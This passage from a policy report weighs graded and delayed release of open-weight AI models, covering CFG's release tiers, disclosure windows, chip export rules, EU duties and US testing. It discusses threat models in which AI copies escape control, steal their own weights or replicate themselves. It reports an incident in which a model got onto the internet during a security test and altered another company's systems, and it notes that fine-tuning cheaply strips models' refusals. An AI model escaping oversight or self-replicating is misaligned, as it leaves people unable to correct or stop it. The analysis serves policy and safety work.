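The premise about planned defences mostly holds for the AI companies' own measures, such as filters and account bans. The events of 2026 strengthened it, since Anthropic could notice suspicious biological research only because the researchers were using Claude on the company's servers. But many other defences work whether or not attackers have the weights. Hospitals can patch their software, DNA companies can screen orders, and governments can control laboratory equipment. CFG itself recommends several of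 these defences. They are worth having under any release policy, but many take years to put in place.

Published weights cannot be recalled, and this argument for withholding them needed no new evidence. One objection is that withholding can also do permanent damage, because a company with exclusive access to a powerful model might use the time to entrench itself. Publishing the weights later would not necessarily undo that. Withholding still leaves the option of publishing, so irreversibility favours short delays more clearly than long ones.

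The weakest premise is that partial limits are feasible. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and experiments with removable modules suggest that a developer might be able to publish a model without its most dangerous knowledge. But a limit achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American company Thinking Machines, describes how the company had four outside organisations test its Inkling models in 2026 and studied what fine-tuning could bring out of them. The company then published the models, mainly because they seemed unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. Even a developer that tests carefully may therefore set its standard by what less careful developers have already released.

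### Loss of control when anyone can run a copy

Unlike misuse, loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them, does not require anyone to have bad intentions. Suppose a company has built a model that occasionally pursues aims nobody gave it. While the model is closed, the company can watch what it does, limit which tools it can use, and switch off every copy, because the model runs on the company's computers. If the company publishes the weights, these precautions don't apply to copies run by others, who decide for themselves whether to take similar ones.

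Publishing a model's weights is a problem even if nearly everyone who runs the model is careful. If 1,000 organisations run it, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping it under control, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. Most failures might be minor, but the outcome depends on the least careful operators, and the developer can't choose who they are.

Open weights make loss of control more likely in other ways too. An operator may accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and someone else might deliberately train it to gather resources without supervision. A closed model would have to steal its own weights to escape, while a published model's weights are already on thousands of disks. If researchers later learned how to make models reliably do what people intend, old copies would stay as they were.

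Changes to training might help careless operators. In an experiment described in the Effective Altruism Forum post, researchers added many texts about well-behaved AI to a model's original training data, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 45 to 9 per cent. Adding the texts only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. This may be harder to undo than ordinary safety training, but somebody who wants a dangerous model could still try to train the misaligned behaviour back in.

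There are good objections to treating loss of control as a reason to limit release now. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves loss of control out of its risk analysis because it found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. Some of the most disturbing incidents had involved agents running on closed models, a point conceded in a Tech Policy Press article that argued for including open models in government risk reviews. These incidents show that keeping the weights private does not guarantee control. But OpenAI hosted the models its agents ran on, so it could cut the agents off once it knew what they were doing. Nobody could have cut off agents running on thousands of private copies.

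Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten relies on the closed developers' lead of about six months. He argues that this lead would help a great deal, but only if the developers had learned to control their own models and somebody used the time well. Finding and stopping rogue copies afterwards might require governments to inspect private computers around the world. He thinks people who fear concentrated power should find such inspections much more alarming than a limit on publishing a few models.

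If the leading developers have not learned to control their models, open weights may be a secondary problem. danielms argues that current open models can't start improving themselves and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them for self-improvement. A rogue copy spreading across the internet might also gain much less power than an AI that a government or large company has put in charge of important systems.

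The risk of losing control is therefore a weak argument against releasing the open models of 2026, but a strong one against releasing a model that could earn money, rent computers and copy itself without human help. That is close to the threshold at which Ryan Greenblatt would oppose publication. Testers would need to leave a margin below that threshold, because people keep improving the software that lets a model act, and a published model may be able to do more a year later with the same weights.

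### The Centre's tiers

CFG's proposal in *Beyond the Binary* works roughly as follows:

1. Government safety institutes, such as the UK's AISI, set thresholds for dangerous abilities and publish methods of testing for them. Specialists in weapons and cybersecurity help, and security agencies may contribute classified information.
2. Before publishing a model, its developer assesses it against these standards. The evidence could take the form of a "safety case", a document that makes precise claims about the model's safety and sets out the evidence and reasoning for each.
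3. The result determines who gets access and on what conditions.

| Result of the assessment | Access |
|---|---|
| Low risk, as for most models | Anyone may download the weights |
| Above a danger threshold, but with clear scientific benefits | Only researchers with checked credentials may download them, and they must keep them secure |
| Useful to study, but too risky to hand over | People work with the model in a "sandbox", a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights |
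| No safe form of release | The developer does not release it |

CFG says models already published need not be withdrawn. It would prefer formal international standards but expects them to take too long, so it wants the safety institutes to start. Its main omission is that it names no one with the power to refuse a release, so a developer who disagreed with an institute's threshold could publish the weights anyway. CFG also does not say where the thresholds should be, so people who agree on the tiers may disagree completely about which models belong in them.

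The *Framework*, which came out in November 2026, gives developers more guidance on how to make the judgement. Staff at Z.ai and at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it. It sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model with ordinary documentation, should use a staged or restricted release for a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one.

To choose a zone, the developer considers what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do after altering it, who might want to, and where people might use it. The developer then weighs that danger against society's ability to cope. The same model might be red today and yellow in two years if hospitals patch their computers faster. The proposal also includes stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones with similar abilities, and regular reviews of whether many small increases in risk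 have added up.

Z.ai would still assess its own models, and the *Framework* presents the company's handling of GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release. But it commits a leading open-weight developer, at least on paper, to the principle that some models should stay private.

### A fixed head start for defenders

A disclosure period is simpler. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw often tells the maker privately and publishes the details after an agreed time, whether or not the maker has fixed it. A developer could similarly give selected defenders access to a model through its own service, announce a release date, and publish the weights on that date.

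The fixed date stops officials from extending a review indefinitely and competitors from lobbying for further delay. It also gives maintainers a deadline. But the weights come out even if the defenders are not ready.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this choice. A "defender-first window" helps only if defenders have their protection working before two things happen: the developer publishes the weights, and attackers get a comparable model some other way, such as theft or a rival's release. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers take a little over a year on average to find a substitute. Assuming that all the waiting times are random with a constant rate, the chance that a typical defender is protected in time is:

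| Length of window | Defenders need 2 months on average | Defenders need 6 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 20% | 7% |
| 3 months | 71% | 35% |
| 6 months | 84% | 52% |

Commey chose his baseline to illustrate the model, so the table's figures are not forecasts. If attackers needed only four months on average to find a substitute, the 71 per cent would fall to about 60. Still, the table suggests that a two-week delay can do little for slow organisations, and that they would gain more from working three times as fast than from a window twice as long.

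Commey also argues that a long restriction can delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. In his baseline, about 61 per cent of sophisticated attackers but only 50 per cent of ordinary defenders would have a comparable model within a year without a release, so publishing immediately would give new access to a larger share of the defenders. But amateur attackers gain almost the full benefit of a release because they can't steal weights or train a substitute, so limits would hinder them the most and governments and rich criminal gangs the least. Commey found that each policy he compared, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, was best under some assumptions.

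### Vetted users and hosting sites

CFG compares vetted downloads to UK Biobank and similar collections of medical data, which check researchers before giving them access. The comparison is useful for deciding how to check people, but Meta limited the first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights were public within a week. Because a single leak can make the weights public, a sandbox is safer than a vetted download for the most dangerous models, and the host could let researchers run fine-tuning experiments on its own machines.

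The *Framework* identifies websites that distribute models, and companies that run them for customers, as the main places where anyone can still check users after release. A website such as Hugging Face or China's ModelScope could verify people's identities before they download a restricted model. It could also keep the original restrictions attached when someone uploads an altered copy, which the *Framework* says does not happen reliably now. And it could remove versions altered to stop them refusing requests, many of which can be found with a simple search.

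Hugging Face already works with Protect AI, a security company whose software has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models there, according to *Beyond the Binary*. A site can therefore check models on a large scale, but malicious code is much easier to detect than dangerous knowledge. Some researchers and security teams also have good reasons to use a model that does not refuse requests, and removing a model from a website mostly stops casual users.

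Duties on companies that run models may work better for the largest models, since few people have the hardware to run those privately. A company that rents access to GLM-5.3 could check its customers and keep records much as a closed developer does. Attackers with their own servers could avoid these checks, but many amateurs could not, and the company would lose some customers who want privacy.

### One hacking model under two procedures

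In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a model on 1 March. Outside testers fine-tune it as an attacker would and discover that it can find previously unknown flaws in common software and that it takes over a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts. The model has no unusual knowledge of biology.

Under CFG's tiers, a safety institute's standards put this model above the threshold for hacking. The developer cannot rely on the model's refusals, so it keeps the weights private, offers security researchers a sandbox, and perhaps lets a few approved laboratories download the model. Nothing changes automatically on 1 June, but the developer can ask for a new assessment when it has new evidence, for example that maintainers have fixed most of the flaws the model can find. Until then, a small business without approval has to wait for access.

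Under a three-month disclosure period, selected defenders start using the model on 1 March and the developer publishes the weights on 1 June. Suppose the defenders find 1,000 flaws, and users have installed fixes for 700 of them by 1 June. The small business can then download the model and check its own systems, but attackers can also download it and search for the remaining 300 flaws.

For a model like this, the disclosure period is probably better if most organisations can patch within three months, because it lets everyone use the model and nobody can prolong the restriction for commercial reasons. If hospitals and water companies need a year, the tiers are safer. But if the testers had found that the model could help an amateur make a pandemic virus, three months of preparation would achieve almost nothing, and the developer should keep the weights private.

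A foreign developer could also publish an equally capable model on 1 May, and defenders would lose the last month of the window. Under the tiers, the first model would stay restricted even though attackers could download its equal, and the institute would have to decide whether the restriction still did any good. A sensible policy might combine a fixed disclosure period for hacking capabilities with no automatic release for models that can sustain themselves or help make biological weapons.

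### Gatekeepers and foreign developers

Advocates of open models question who would write these standards. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, existing guidance consists of inconclusive standards and opaque thresholds that mainly reflect the practices of closed developers, who can comply more easily because they control access to their models. That complaint is fair for any rule that requires a developer to monitor every user. But part of the disadvantage reflects a real difference in the ability to respond to misuse, which closed developers have and open ones mostly lack. The essay also treats restrictions as a last resort that requires confident evidence, which may not exist until people have downloaded the model.

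The Cato Institute sees a greater danger in the government favouring one type of model, and notes that the leaders of closed laboratories have been criticising their open competitors as inherently risky. Graded release would give those laboratories several ways to influence the outcome, since they employ many of the experts a safety institute would need and might help choose which "trusted defenders" get early access. Public criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this problem. A fixed disclosure date would reduce it further, because a company could not use a supposed safety review to delay a rival for years.

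The lack of control over foreign developers is harder to answer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to make developing safer ones a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the protection from competition law that they want, so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. In return, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluations of the risks. It admits that few models would be both strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

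This could give businesses a good alternative to Chinese models, but attackers could still choose whichever model was most dangerous. Graded release therefore needs the cooperation of every country with a leading open-weight developer. That would be hard to get, though only a few countries have such developers at present. Z.ai's work with Concordia suggests that not all Chinese developers oppose the idea.

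### Support since August 2026

Alexander wrote in August that most AI safety organisations were quietly neutral on open weights. Casper's talk and the first version of *Beyond the Binary* date from 2025, so neither is evidence that the events of 2026 changed anyone's mind. Concordia's work on the *Framework* is the clearest recent example of a safety organisation supporting graded release, but even that document gives little attention to loss of control.

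Anthropic has continued to warn about open-weight models. In November its head of international business, Guillaume Princen, said they carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, replied that closed models have vulnerabilities too, and that people can fix the ones they can see. Anthropic still denies wanting a blanket ban on open-weight models.

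Others who worry about AI have emphasised the benefits of openness or different priorities. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper in favour of withholding some highly capable models, is now at the Tony Blair Institute. In October she said the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). She has not necessarily changed her mind, because her 2023 paper also treated spreading control over AI as a benefit worth preserving. On 24 November danielms called for a law to stop frontier AI development, but said this did not require banning open-weight models.

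## What governments do in 2026 about testing, computing power and use

CFG did not say who would have the power to refuse a release under its tiers. Governments can act on an open-weight model at four points: when a developer trains it, when the developer publishes the weights, when another company hosts it, and when someone uses it. In 2026 the United States acted mainly at the training stage. The European Union has rules that apply at release, and China could stop the release of most of the strongest open models, because Chinese companies make them.

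| Point | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | American licences for data centres abroad that rent many advanced chips to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Release | European safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Release | American government tests of leading closed models | Voluntary |
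| Hosting | American ban on hosting models that fail a safety test | Proposed |
| Use | Disclosure by American companies of the Chinese models they use | Planned, according to press reports in November |
| Use | Priority for prosecuting break-ins carried out with AI | Ordered in June |

### Renting chips abroad

Since 2022 companies have needed an American licence to ship NVIDIA's H100 chips to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to advanced chips sent elsewhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not say whether this covered a Chinese company that rented time on the chips. Data centres in South-East Asia then bought large numbers of the chips and sold the computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

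On 19 November 2026 BIS published a rule to stop this, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will use its chips to give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also applies to access through an intermediary and to work split between linked data centres. Chips already installed abroad can need a licence if the operator starts renting them out in this way. BIS decides applications case by case.

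The limit is roughly equal to 750 H100s, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 750 chips would need about four months to repeat the main training of DeepSeek R1's base model, and about 13 months for a run of 10²⁵ operations. So a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to fine-tune a model or train a modest one, but probably not enough to train a new flagship in reasonable time. The limit hardly affects attackers, since eight H200s are enough to run GLM-5.3.

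The rule applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, regardless of whether it will publish the model. A Chinese company would need the same licence to train a model it planned to keep closed, while an American or French company can rent as many chips as it likes to train one it will publish. The rule slows open releases only because so many of the best open models are Chinese.

BIS also used the rule to repeal a January 2025 licence requirement for exporting model weights, which it had never enforced. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the requirement covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right "chokepoints". The June order against Anthropic,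 for example, worked only because the company hosted its models.

### The reported delays

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but another unnamed source said the company expected a gap of 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had already dropped a $150 million deal for NVIDIA chips in an Indonesian data centre.

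If American developers kept up their pace, a six-month delay could roughly double the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured in hacking. That would give defenders far more time than Z.ai's two-week delay did. But Moonshot's estimate assumes the company loses all access. Some operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. BIS may grant some of the licences.

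Developers can also improve a model without training a new base model. Z.ai built GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 also suddenly improved at hacking without a new base model. A rule that mainly restricts the largest training runs could miss the next improvement of this kind.

The effects will differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign controls. The rule may therefore delay Chinese developers now but make the next such rule less effective.

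The rule also has legal weaknesses. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. BIS now says the 2023 rule covered such rentals all along.

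American policy on chips has also moved in more than one direction. In January, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the bureau would consider exports of the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, case by case. In May, the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

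A shortage of chips may even encourage open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese companies struggle to serve their customers and train their next models with the chips they have. When a company publishes its weights, others can serve many of the model's users. If the new rule makes chips scarcer, Chinese developers may release fewer strong models but have more reason to publish the weights of each one.

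### Blocking distillation

American companies have also tried to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The same month, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies warned of distillation on an "industrial" scale, according to the Manhattan Institute. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

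People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed both companies, and one said the safeguards were partly responsible for the late release of GLM-5.5. Chan expects them to affect smaller, more frequent releases first, because developers use other models' answers mostly in the later stages of training. The chip rule should matter more for the large initial training runs behind flagship models.

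Like the chip rule, the safeguards apply whether the Chinese developer plans an open or a closed model. They also depend on every American developer of strong models taking part. One of the Reuters sources said Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. A company can watch for distillation only on a service it runs, so each strong model that an American developer publishes gives competitors a source of answers that nobody can monitor.

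### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these, such as writing technical documentation for regulators, if the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Even if they publish the weights, developers of such models must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce any systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

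The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047. The largest Llama 3.1 model crossed it, while R1's base model used about a third of the computing power needed to reach it. Kimi K3 would reach it after about 16 trillion tokens of training, slightly more than DeepSeek used for R1's base, so it is probably close to the threshold or over it. Some smaller models may not qualify for the exemption either, because the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences with special terms for large users. This probably rules out Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose licence has a revenue condition.

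Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or distribution in Europe, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require permission before release, and a recall cannot remove copies that people have already saved on private disks. The Commission therefore has most influence over companies that do business in Europe and hope to publish more models there.

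Three days before the duties began to apply in August 2025, CFG wrote in the first version of *Beyond the Binary* that existing governance was not equipped for the risks of open weights. This is still largely true of modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the work uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Someone who spends $200 removing a model's refusals uses far less than that.

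### The American tests

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order to create a testing programme for the most advanced models. The programme includes classified tests run by the NSA and a period for government review before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. But the final order made the programme voluntary and ruled out mandatory licences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

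Officials described the programme to AI companies at a private meeting on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the programme would exempt open models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open models would be exempt. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relied on American news reports, the programme covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. It could include open models later if they improved enough.

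These accounts are consistent, but they seem to come from unnamed people describing the same meeting. The White House had still not published the programme in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without an official text, outsiders cannot confirm the exemption or tell how much improvement would end it.

Despite the exemption, CAISI has tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which it could do without permission because their weights were published. But by then anyone could download them too, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The order allows up to 30 days for review, about twice as long as Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3.

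Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues against the exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy argues that this business decision is no reason to test that version less carefully.

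MacCarthy is right about that, but his reply to people who think such tests are pointless is less persuasive. They say the tested model will be harmless but criminals will use a version with its safeguards removed. He answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. But that is harder to do unnoticed, because the developer controls any fine-tuning and can inspect it. A better answer is that the government could fine-tune the model before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

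### Hosting and use

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. Critics say law-abiding companies would comply while criminals downloaded the model abroad. MacCarthy compares this argument to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that most people would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model on rented servers. American law can reach Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies. A ban would therefore stop many amateurs, but not a well-funded group with its own servers or an account with a foreign host.

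Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act, although it argues that governments should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. A rule could require hosts to refuse any model that had failed a test. Lawfare also mentions the cruder idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would penalise a host for offering a harmless Chinese model but not for offering a dangerous American one.

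The plan to make American companies disclose which Chinese models they use, which the press reported in November, addresses a different problem. So do limits on what government agencies may buy. The Manhattan Institute cites several reasons for customers to be careful:

- The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet.
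- Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models, and three wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the American government.
- CAISI found in 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents running on leading American models.

These are good reasons for a bank or ministry to know which models it is running. But they don't justify distrusting all open weights, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's study. Disclosure and purchasing rules would not affect criminals, because they don't tell the government what software they use or bid for its contracts.

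The June order included one measure against criminals, telling the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). This relies on existing law and applies equally to open and closed models. But prosecutors have to identify the attacker, and the developer of a downloaded model has no records of how it was used. Many attackers are also abroad, and a prosecution after a pandemic would do very little good.

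### Paying for American open models

Some people would rather give users better models than restrict the ones they have. Just Security argues that stopping American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would send more of the world's users to Chinese models. Many users have already switched, and the Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese companies' share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had passed 45 per cent by April 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly price-conscious developers, so the figure is weak evidence about the whole market.

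The Institute's "safe harbour" would give companies an exemption from competition law in exchange for scheduled open releases. Businesses could then plan around American models, which now come out irregularly. But a company that would lose its exemption if it missed a release date would have a strong reason to want an easy risk evaluation. The plan would be safer if a company that postponed a release because of a failed test could keep its exemption.

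Hedlin wants the government to publish performance and safety standards and promise tens of billions of dollars to companies whose open models meet them. The payments could reward developers for work they now have little commercial reason to do, such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. Agencies could also prefer secure American open models to closed ones, and the leading closed developers could sell smaller American companies the right to distil their models.

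### Beijing's two aims

The Chinese government could do more than any other to limit open releases. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness", then turned to security and keeping AI controllable, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Some observers took the speech as a promise to keep publishing, but Webster thinks they quoted only half of Xi's position. Chinese rules on generative AI also require equal emphasis on development and security. In Webster's view, Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

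Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, through the law or by other means. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They also had reasons to welcome the releases, which spread Chinese technology abroad, attract investors to Chinese startups and put pressure on American companies' prices.

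Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger for Beijing to act on open models than dissent. He doubts the common prediction that it will act once the models help dissidents organise, because Chinese internet users have to verify their identities and the state watches the platforms that reach large audiences. Someone who ran a powerful model in private would still need those platforms to reach the public. Webster was writing on 17 August, before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The government did not stop that release, even though the model could build working browser exploits.

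An agreement between the United States and China could therefore do what American law cannot. MacCarthy suggests starting with a few shared dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and making access to the American market depend on passing safety tests. He thinks the United States lost some bargaining power by exempting open models. Hedlin adds that if the United States has no leading open models of its own to limit, China may see limits on open weights as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. After Trump and Xi met in September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that their governments would hold talks on AI.
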